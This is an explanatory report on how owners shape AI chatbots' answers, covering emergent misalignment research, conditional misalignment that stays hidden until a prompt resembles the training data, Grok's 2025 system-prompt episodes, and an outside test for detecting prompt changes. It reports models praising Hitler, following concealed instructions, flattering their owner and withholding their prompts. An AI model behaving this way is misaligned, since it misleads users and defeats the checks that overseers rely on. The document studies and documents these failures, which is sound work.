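Research on this kind of spread grew quickly in 2025, when Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The training set had 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw but didn't mention it. The tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

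*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned in this sense, and 65% were when the questions resembled coding tasks. In the original tests, neither of two control sets caused broad misalignment. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. So the insecure code alone wasn't enough. It also mattered that the assistant had apparently given it to users who didn't want it, without telling them it was insecure.

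Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad answers in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Tuning on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while tuning on correct answers caused no misalignment. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model tuned on bad car advice listed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

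The training examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that tuning GPT-4.1 on strange tastes in art, music and books, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some emergent misalignment. Tuning on popular tastes had no such effect.

### Learning what kind of speaker gives such answers

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters, or personas, from its pre-training text. Tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give it, since this is an easy way to reduce the training penalty. The model then also shows those personas' other habits.

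Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Tam used to find partisan features in Llama. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds mostly to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

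In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they mostly found stories about villains and domination.

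Tuning may also shift answers partly by damaging earlier safety training, which is the explanation the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. But Wang and colleagues got the same broad misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Damage also wouldn't explain why tuning on left- and right-leaning economics answers moves a model in opposite directions.

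The tone of training answers can change how a model responds on other subjects, even when their content is accurate. Graham and colleagues tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. They presented the tuned model with dangerous beliefs, such as a user's reasons for skipping chemotherapy. Its resistance to such beliefs fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tuning on a plain scientific version of the answers instead raised resistance to 0.82.

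For political opinions, the shared features may be more general than any character. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned four small models to the left and to the right on one of six subjects at a time. About 4% of the neurons (individual units in the models' layers) responded differently in the left and right versions whatever the subject. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original moved its answers to the right on all six subjects. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one subject mostly changed answers on that subject.

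Some of the spread may come from associations between words. After right-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 became a little more likely to prefer turning right at a fork in the road, and after left-leaning training it preferred left. A conservative persona would not easily explain the preference for right turns.

No public evidence ties Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, or any other particular Grok failure, to the persona explanation, though Grok seems an obvious candidate for it. A model tuned towards the politically incorrect answers Musk wanted might well adopt the character of someone who also writes offensive posts. Graham and colleagues cite the July posts as an example of how fragile control over a model is, but they didn't investigate the cause. To establish a link, xAI would have to compare versions of Grok trained with and without the suspect examples.

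### Limiting the spread

The simplest defence is to mix in other data. Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models, adding an equal number of ordinary questions about programming, productivity and household tasks. The right-leaning model's average shift on other subjects nearly disappeared (−0.02), and only two of the ten subjects still shifted significantly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, and all ten subjects still shifted significantly. Graham and colleagues suggest that the rightward shift is easier to dilute because it goes against GPT-4.1's original lean.

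The amount of bad training data needed to cause misalignment varies by subject. In tests by Wang and colleagues, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took 75%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when chat data was mixed in, only one of six models tuned on harmful advice was significantly misaligned, at 18%.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes selecting extra training examples that a bad persona would predict poorly, so that adopting the persona no longer reduces the total penalty. But mixing in answers written by other models tended to make the tuned model incoherent more often.

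Mixing harmless examples into the training data can also hide a problem instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With 90% insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as pieces of Python code. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. They call this conditional misalignment because something in the prompt has to resemble the bad training examples to trigger it.

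Repairing a model afterwards has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues needed 120 examples of secure code to reduce a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good chat, but a coding prompt still produced misaligned answers about ten times as often as the standard questions did, though only 0.41% of the time.

In another approach, called inoculation prompting, the developer gives each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction before release. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but replied to English questions in English. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment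 from training on insecure code and on odd tastes.

The invented tax example shows why this could work. If an instruction asks for an argument for lower taxes, conservatives and others would both write one. The answer is then no evidence of the speaker's politics, and the odds that the speaker is conservative stay at 1 to 9. Tan and colleagues didn't test the method on political opinions, though.

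*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the inoculation instruction brings the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that more innocent prompts can do this too. Their inoculated models, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described a "maximally truth-seeking AI", and especially often when it encouraged political incorrectness. Neither prompt had this effect on the original GPT-4.1. Owners such as Musk favour both kinds of instruction, so they would need to test a tuned model with the system prompt it will use.

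Owners with access to the weights can also freeze the general political neurons during tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduces the spread to other subjects by about 20%. That figure seems to be the average absolute drop in their error score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.42, so about a third of the spread disappeared.

### An owner who tunes only on tax policy

If an owner tuned an answer engine on 200 answers that all argued for lower taxes, its answers on other subjects would probably move right too. Going by the GPT-4.1 results, the shift would be between 0.11 and 0.32 on crime and between 0.08 and 0.17 on health. The style of the examples could account for most of that variation. The owner could predict the direction of the shift, but not its size or the answer to a particular question about bail or vaccines. Adding 200 ordinary examples might remove most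 of the shift, since the diluted right-leaning model showed no significant shift on either subject.

The direction of the shift is also less certain if the owner's views don't usually go together. The right-leaning economics answers favour free markets and are sceptical of government intervention, and people who argue that way usually oppose tariffs. If Trump's company tuned a model on these answers to get support for his tax cuts, the model could also become more critical of his tariffs.

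The owner therefore has to check the tuned model on subjects that the examples never mention. Previewing the effect by putting a few examples in a prompt isn't enough, because in the right-leaning case the preview got the direction of the shift on crime wrong. A short list of test questions can also miss the problem. The conversational right-leaning model gave extreme answers to only one of the eight open questions, the one about Jewish people, and only three times in 20.

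Some test questions should also resemble the training examples, because tuning may change answers on other subjects only when the context is familiar. A model that seems neutral when asked about hospitals might answer differently when asked what hospitals cost the taxpayer. A developer who can read the model's activations may get an earlier warning from them. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Nobody has shown that a similar feature would warn of a political shift.

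## How system prompts steer answers and where they misfire

An owner can change a model's behaviour quickly by giving it new instructions, without a full update (Fortune, 2025). Rewriting the system prompt costs almost nothing and takes effect in the next conversation, whereas retraining means paying for the training and then checking the model on subjects that the training examples didn't cover. xAI has relied on prompt changes so often that most of the public evidence about political prompts comes from Grok.

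### Text that the model continues

The software puts the system prompt in front of the conversation, and the model processes everything as one long text. For each token of its answer, it computes

p(next token | system prompt, conversation so far, answer so far)

The model still computes the probability of each next word from the words before it, as in pre-training, but those words now include the owner's instructions. The instructions don't change the model's weights, so if the owner deletes one, its effect disappears from new conversations.

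An ordinary program with the rule "if a source criticises the owner, delete it" would delete every source that met the condition. A language model has no part that executes instructions this way. It follows them because developers fine-tune it on examples in which the answer does what the instruction asked. This gives the model a tendency to follow instructions, and that tendency can be strong or weak. If an instruction works 99% of the time, a bot that writes 100,000 replies a day would still break it 1,000 times a day.

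The model also responds to what it has learned about the words in an instruction. An owner who writes "politically incorrect" probably means blunt but true, but the phrase also appears online in stand-up comedy, complaints about universities and racial abuse. The message board 4chan has a notorious section with that name.

Suppose one passage in 1,000 comes from writers who post racial abuse, and the phrase is 50 times as common in their writing as in everyone else's. Including the phrase raises the odds that the writer is abusive from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%. Suppose also that a user sneers at somebody's Jewish surname in a post, and that abusive writers are 20 times as likely as others to reply to such a post. The post alone would raise the probability to only about 2%, but the post and the phrase together raise the odds to 1,000:999, or about 50%. An owner who tested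 the new prompt on ordinary questions, and the old prompt on the hostile post, could see little wrong in either test.

A second sneering post would raise the probability to 95% if it counted as much as the first, but it would count for less because posts in the same thread tend to resemble each other. Still, the thread keeps growing while the system prompt stays the same length, so a long conversation can outweigh the owner's instructions. Caveats lower the probability. If the owner adds that claims must be well substantiated, and this halves the odds, the probability after one hostile post falls from 50% to 33%. Fine-tuning against abuse, which the example leaves out, would reduce it further.

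Instructions can also conflict with each other. xAI's prompt of early July 2025 allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but also required it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. If Grok has to discount much of what the media publish, it isn't clear what would substantiate a claim about current politics. In code, a programmer would have to decide which rule takes priority, but a prompt can leave that unresolved, and either rule may prevail from one question to the next. The owner may not discover the conflict until users do.

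### Sources on misinformation, February 2025

In the first of Grok's four well-known episodes in 2025, X users asked it to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation, and its response quoted an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

xAI's explanation came from its cofounder Igor Babuschkin. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, he confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't asked anyone for approval. He added that Musk wasn't involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Users had seen the instruction for themselves, so its existence isn't in doubt. For who added it and why, there is only xAI's word.

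The instruction had to name the two men it protected, so its purpose was obvious to anyone who read it. It also doesn't seem to have made Grok's answers about Musk more favorable. When Fortune asked Grok the same questions for Nolan's article, the reply included "Yes, Elon Musk amplifies disinformation."

An answer engine's answers can change even when its system prompt doesn't. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes later tests, from April, in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities, but different search results could also have produced the softer answers.

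### "White genocide", May 2025

According to xAI, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X early on 14 May. The bot then began replying to unrelated posts with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim that Musk has promoted. One user asked about a picture of a dog and got a long answer about killings of white farmers. The Decoder reports that Aric Toler of the New York Times documented the behaviour first and that Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently.

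xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, was that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its internal policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

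Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View* that the altered prompt never became public. In some replies, Grok claimed to have instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. Models sometimes invent such instructions, so these replies are only weak evidence of the prompt's wording.

Czopek quotes Grok's reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", listed some arguments for it, and then reported that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". The prompt edit affected the subject of the reply much more than its conclusion. If whoever made the edit wanted Grok to endorse the claim, this reply fell well short.

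When users complained that the replies were off topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again. This fits with the software putting the same system prompt before every reply, because a complaint adds to the conversation without removing the instruction.

On 15 May, Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews, on the grounds that "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The figure is well documented. The Decoder suggests that this was an unintended side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly included a general instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". Somebody thinking only of South Africa could easily have written that instruction without realising it would also affect answers about the Holocaust. But the reported wording comes from Grok, and xAI hasn't confirmed the connection. By 21 May, Grok was answering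 questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

Such scepticism doesn't always go so wrong. Fortune reports that the system prompt update from around that time also told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Similar instructions may therefore have quite different effects, depending on their exact wording and the rest of the prompt.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

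xAI updated the published prompt again over the weekend of 4 July. This update added the permission to make "politically incorrect" claims and the instruction about media bias. According to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, the media instruction continued with "No need to repeat this to the user", so people who hadn't read the prompt on GitHub wouldn't have known about it.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Users had been asking it to respond to a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had described children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists".

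Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other software that feeds the X bot accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether a problem goes away, and identified three lines:

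- a description of Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- an instruction to work out a post's tone and context and answer in kind
- an instruction to write "just like a human" and hold the reader's interest, without repeating what the post already contained

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever earlier posts in the thread contained, including hate speech. Only the first line concerns politics. The other two would look harmless in a customer service bot's instructions, but matching the tone of an abusive thread means writing more abuse.

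Some outside evidence fits this account. Sixteen hours after 11 pm Pacific is 6 pm Eastern the next day, and Czopek reports that around that time on 8 July, Grok posted that its earlier replies had been "an unacceptable error". The exchange about Steinberg also shows Grok echoing a hostile thread.

But the fault can't explain everything. Over the weekend, before the old instructions returned, a user asked Grok whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films. Grok's answer began "Yes, Jewish executives". According to MS NOW, NBC News reported that an earlier Grok reply about Jewish people in Hollywood had criticised "antisemitic myths". The weekend's new prompt is an obvious possible cause of the change, but xAI's explanation concentrates on the instructions that arrived later. MS NOW cautions that chatbot replies vary too much to attribute any one of them to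 a particular cue, and that xAI may also have changed Grok in ways it didn't publish.

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Willison reports that the line about not being afraid to offend isn't in the published history of Grok's prompts. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that old instructions had come back through other software. But xAI had promised after the May episode that the public would be able to review every change to Grok's prompts, and the published history was missing a line that xAI itself blamed. Willison recommends that xAI update the published history automatically whenever it puts a new prompt into use.

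xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The two are hard to separate. What an instruction does depends on the model that receives it, as Dubiński and colleagues found when they encouraged political incorrectness in different versions of GPT-4.1. xAI's tests can show that removing the three lines helped, but they don't show that every model would have reacted to those lines by praising Hitler. Trying the same prompt and threads on several models would give a better idea of how much Grok's training contributed.

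### Praise for Musk, November 2025

In the fourth episode, in November 2025, Grok began praising Musk to an absurd degree. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* quotes Grok calling him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. xAI appeared to be deleting such posts. Nobody has shown that a prompt change caused the episode.

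Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, traces the episode to an insult from the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, after which X users began asking Grok to assess Musk. Grok rated him a better role model than Jesus and predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson at boxing. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked the bot with loaded questions. Kirschenbaum reports that many others suspected xAI had trained Grok on feedback that rewarded flattery.

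Musk may have a point, since a question about boxing Mike Tyson invites a silly answer. But if the questions were the whole cause, Grok should have praised other people in the same way. A tester could have checked this by asking each question many times about Musk and about someone else, such as Warren Buffett. Musk's explanation would look much better if Grok also said Buffett would beat Tyson. If Grok said this only about Musk, something in the training, the prompt or the search results must have favoured him.

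Flattery like this goes further than the owner intended. An owner may well want a chatbot that speaks well of him, but Musk himself made fun of some of the answers.

### Replaying old prompts

The four episodes attracted attention because the answers were so strange, which makes them a poor guide to what prompts usually do. The New York Times ran a more systematic test, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask the questions with system prompts xAI had used on different dates, then compared the thousands of answers.

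By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which could mean that those answers hadn't moved, but FlowingData reproduces a passage from the Times that describes them as moving left. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports that the gap between subject areas grew.

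The overall count is fairly weak evidence of a general move to the right. More than half of 41 is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If each answer that moved had an equal chance of going either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would happen about 31% of the time. The pattern by subject is more interesting, and an instruction to distrust the media and official sources could explain it. Such an instruction isn't inherently right-wing, and much of the writing that shares this distrust is probably libertarian. Libertarians tend to side with the right on taxes and with the left on abortion. Neither the Times's results nor xAI's prompts confirm this explanation.

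The test also included the question about political violence whose answer had annoyed Musk in June. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say which side had been more violent "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". This answer was about incidents, whereas the one Musk objected to had also covered deaths. Whether either answer is correct depends on which incidents are counted.

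Answers could also change overnight. According to New England Public Media (2025), a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", a concern he has long promoted. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes him calling the first answer an "idiotic response". Many answers to such a question are defensible, so a small adjustment is probably enough to change which one Grok gives.

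xAI's changes didn't all go in one direction. After the antisemitic posts, it temporarily rolled back the prompt, and heise reports that the answers moved significantly to the left. Days later xAI reversed this. The prompt of 11 July warned Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 8 July, Grok had answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and giving the number as two. So at least one answer on a social issue moved right while most of those that moved left were on social issues. On 15 July, xAI returned to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

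The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the view that the prompt has a large effect, though the public bot also differs in other ways, such as the threads it replies to.

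A replay isolates the effect of the prompt. If the same model answers the same questions with two different prompts, any consistent difference must come from the prompts. But a replay can't show what users saw at the time. A model that xAI has since retrained may react differently to old instructions. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, in the middle of the period, and The Decoder reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" permission from Grok 3's prompt while Grok 4's prompt had one. A replay also leaves out the X posts and web pages of the day, and any instructions that xAI never published.

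When the Times asked the question about violence using the May prompt, the model refused to choose a side, but in June the live bot had told a user that right-wing violence was more frequent and deadly. If the live bot was still using the May prompt then, something other than the prompt caused the difference, possibly the user's thread or a web search.

### How far an instruction holds

Kröger and Barkett consider it an open question whether anyone can reliably steer a language model to a coherent ideology. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this depends on what the owner wants to change.

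Established facts are hard to override with a system prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* found that models often stick to a well-known fact when the prompt contradicts it, and Slocum and colleagues found that, under questioning, models tend to drop claims that appear only in a prompt. If an owner writes "Trump won the 2020 election" into a system prompt, the model may still answer that Biden won, or it may accept the claim at first and then drop it when a user mentions the electoral votes.

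Opinions are easier to move, but the effect varies by subject. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning prompt moved GPT-4.1's answers on economics but hardly affected its average answer on other subjects. The Times's results look similar. Answers moved clearly to the right on government and the economy but not on most social issues.

An owner can therefore often change a chatbot's answer to one contested question within a day, as Musk apparently did, but can't easily predict what else will change. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally alter a chatbot's responses. He compared the phrase "politically incorrect" to a dial that releases a flood of such posts when turned. Prompt changes may be less predictable than a dial, because the same change may not have the same effect each time.

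Testing the new prompt before release would help if the tests resembled real use, which for a bot on X includes long, hostile threads as well as single questions. The owner should also test instructions in combination, since xAI blamed three lines acting together. Ten instructions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is a good reason to keep the prompt short.

Evidence about other owners is much thinner, partly because most companies keep their prompts secret. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly in response to shifting politics in Washington. Two of the seven were overtly political products, and the newer chatbots on conservative social media sites performed unevenly. Quiz scores can't show whether a result came from the prompt, the training or the retrieved sources, so they don't establish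 whether other owners steer their chatbots more effectively with prompts than Musk does.

### Detecting a change from outside

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, still has a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub, but after July 2025 outsiders had good reason not to rely on it alone. Asking the chatbot for its prompt isn't dependable either. Willison relayed a report that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, wouldn't show its instructions, though he added that a display fault might be the cause.

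Kröger and Barkett use the answers instead. They adapt a statistical test that Levin and colleagues (2025) designed to find out whether two services use the same system prompt. It needs no access to the prompt or the weights:

1. Write some open questions related to the subject of interest. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment.
2. Ask each question several times and save the answers. Do the same again later.
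3. Use a separate language model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Average the embeddings in each batch to get μ₁ and μ₂, and compute their cosine similarity, s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|). It equals 1 if the two averages point in exactly the same direction.
5. For each question, mix the earlier and later answers, divide them at random into two new batches, and compute s again. Repeat this many times.

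If nothing has changed, the real batches should look much like the random ones. The p-value is the share of random divisions in which the similarity is at or below that of the real division. The test reports a change if the p-value is below 0.05. Mixing answers only within each question keeps differences between questions from looking like a change over time.

To simulate an owner's interference, Kröger and Barkett added a religious outlook or belief in a conspiracy theory to short neutral prompts. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompts told the model to let the belief influence its answers without mentioning it, and the questions were about politics in general. To check for false alarms, they gave both batches in some pairs the same prompt.

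| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

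The test gave the right answer in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the experiment and model. It was right every time for Grok 4, but all 37 detections involved the same change, a conservative Christian worldview that Kröger and Barkett added by hand to xAI's long prompt. This result shows that the method can work with a realistic prompt, but not how often it would catch other edits.

The test is also very sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. An alarm therefore doesn't mean that the politics of the answers have changed, let alone whether they moved left or right. Somebody has to score the answers for stance to find that out.

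Repeated checks also produce false alarms. At a threshold of 0.05, a monitor that tests one subject every day would report about 18 changes a year even if nothing had changed. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem and point to standard statistical corrections, but they simulated only a single step and did not test changes to training or retrieval. An answer engine that searches the web would give different answers after an election even if its owner had done nothing, so a monitor should also track similar engines and look for changes that only one of them shows.

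A monitor also has to test the version of the product that the public uses. The instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025 affected the bot that replies on X. Someone testing Grok through its API, or with single questions in a fresh chat, could have missed the fault.

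## How search results bring in facts the owner disputes

Most answer engines now search the web before they answer, and some of the pages they find contain statements the owner denies. An owner can limit which websites the engine uses but usually can't control what those websites publish.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks whether tariffs have helped the stock market. A typical system deals with this in five steps, and the owner has a different amount of control at each one:

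1. The model, or a smaller program, turns the question into one or more searches, such as "tariffs stock market August 2025". The owner can influence this through the system prompt but often leaves it to the developer.
2. The search software ignores every website that source selection doesn't allow. The owner writes the list, which makes this the most direct control that a customer renting a model has.
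3. The software ranks the remaining passages by how well they match the search. Many systems do this by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that Kröger and Barkett used to compare answers. An owner who rents the search engine generally has to accept the developer's ranking.
4. The software copies the best matches into the model's input. Some developers let the owner set how many.
5. The model writes an answer from the passages, the instructions and what it learned in training. The owner can tell it to rely only on the passages, but a model doesn't always follow its prompt.

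The model may see very little of each page. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of AI agents, follows widely used search tools in giving each result a title, a web address and a short excerpt. Its excerpts are the first 40 words of each article. An article that opens with a politician's claim and gives the official figures in the sixth paragraph would seem to support the claim, unless the software also opened the full page.

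Source selection allows or blocks web addresses, so it can't remove individual claims from a page. Suppose one in ten passages about tariffs on the permitted websites mentions an official figure that the owner disputes. If the software gives the model ten of these passages at random, the chance that at least one mentions the figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To keep that chance below 10%, the owner would need websites where only about one passage in a hundred mentions it. In practice the chance is probably higher, because a user who asks for a figure will get passages that contain figures.

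### Truth Search AI

Trump Media began a public test of Truth Search AI on 6 August 2025, at first only on the web version of Truth Social (Trump Media, 2025). In the announcement, Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

The tool's citations came from very few outlets. In all seven answers Axios collected, FoxNews.com was the most common source or the only one, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's public site answered the same questions using a mix of sources that included Wikipedia, Reddit, YouTube, NPR and Politico.

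It's hard to see how this could have happened without source selection, but Trump Media never confirmed using it. Perplexity could only call it probable because it can't see its customers' settings. Trump Media didn't reply to Axios, and its reply to Harwell attacked the Washington Post, which published his article.

Harwell turned several of Trump's recent posts into questions, and the tool's answers contradicted most of the posts. In November 2025, the news site The Bulwark asked the tool five questions of its own. The New Republic's *Trump's Truth Social AI Chatbot Is Hilariously Backfiring* reprints shortened versions of the answers.

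| Subject | Harwell's test, August 2025 | The Bulwark's test, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | They are a tax on Americans | US importers pay them and largely pass the cost on |
| 2020 election | It wasn't stolen | Courts, Trump's advisers and investigators found no evidence that it was |
| 6 January 2021 | A violent "insurrection", linked to baseless claims of fraud | A pro-Trump crowd, mobilised around his false claims, breached the Capitol |
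| Crime in Washington | Not "totally out of control"; violent crime fell substantially through 2024 | – |
| Tariffs and the stock market | Recent gains had other causes, such as higher corporate earnings | – |
| Wars Trump has ended since January 2025 | – | None |
| Grocery prices since January 2025 | – | Up modestly |

Some of these contradictions are stronger than others. The answer on crime cited FBI and Justice Department figures that stopped at the end of 2024, but Trump was writing in August 2025. A crime rate can also be high while it is falling, so the figures count against his claim without refuting it. The answer on wars depends on the word "formally", because the tool found no verified case of Trump formally ending one. When The Bulwark asked whether Trump had lied about the election, the tool answered "Yes" but mostly gave evidence that his claim was false, and showing that he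 lied would also require evidence that he knew it was false.

The conflict is clear on tariffs, which Trump has said "cost Americans nothing", according to The Independent's *Trump's own Truth Social AI tool is calling BS on his claims*.

The tool also agreed with Trump when the sources supported him. When Harwell asked whether AI was among the most important technological revolutions in history, as Trump had said, the tool answered that this was widely recognised.

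The contradictions continued after three months of embarrassing coverage. Trump Media may have had no easy way to stop them, or may not have tried. It had said it aimed to make more information available to users, and had promised only to refine the search in response to their feedback.

The tool was still running in May 2026, but the reporter for CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026) found that it kept crashing. Trump Media had lost more than $700 million in 2025 on revenue of $3.7 million, so it may not have been spending much on the tool. When the reporter asked for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources the tool cited were from Fox News. That is only one query, but it suggests that the restriction on sources was still in place.

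### A Fox News article that favoured Obama

When Harwell asked Truth Search AI about the best president, it ranked Barack Obama first among the living ones. Its answer relied on a Fox News article from shortly after Trump's second inauguration.

This can happen even when the system works as intended. A search for "best president" looks for pages that compare presidents, and a report of a poll does that. The article passed source selection because it was on a permitted website. The model then had a passage with a clear ranking, and wrote that Obama came first. The poll doesn't really answer the question, since popularity isn't the same as being the best and most presidents are dead. But there is no official record of the best president, and a poll was probably the closest thing the search could find.

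Fox News has many commentators who admire Trump, which may be why Trump Media chose it. But it also has reporters who cover polls, court rulings and inflation figures, and a filter based on web addresses lets in their reporting along with the commentary.

An owner who wanted to keep out the poll could block that article, but someone would have to find it first, and then the next one. The owner could also have a program discard every passage that contradicts his positions. The program would need an up-to-date list of those positions on everything users might ask about, and it would leave the model with no search results to use on subjects where even friendly outlets report unwelcome facts.

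David Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, told Harwell that people in power can insist that what was true yesterday no longer is, but they can't change what people "actually said in previous years" if somebody has archived it. He is right about the archive, but an answer engine uses only the parts that its search can reach. An owner can exclude the New York Times archives from that search, but this does less to hide a disputed fact when the permitted outlets have also reported it. Fox News, for example, also reported in November 2020 that Biden had won. An owner can also add new pages, as Musk has with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok edits, but doing so doesn't remove the old ones.

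### What an unrestricted search finds

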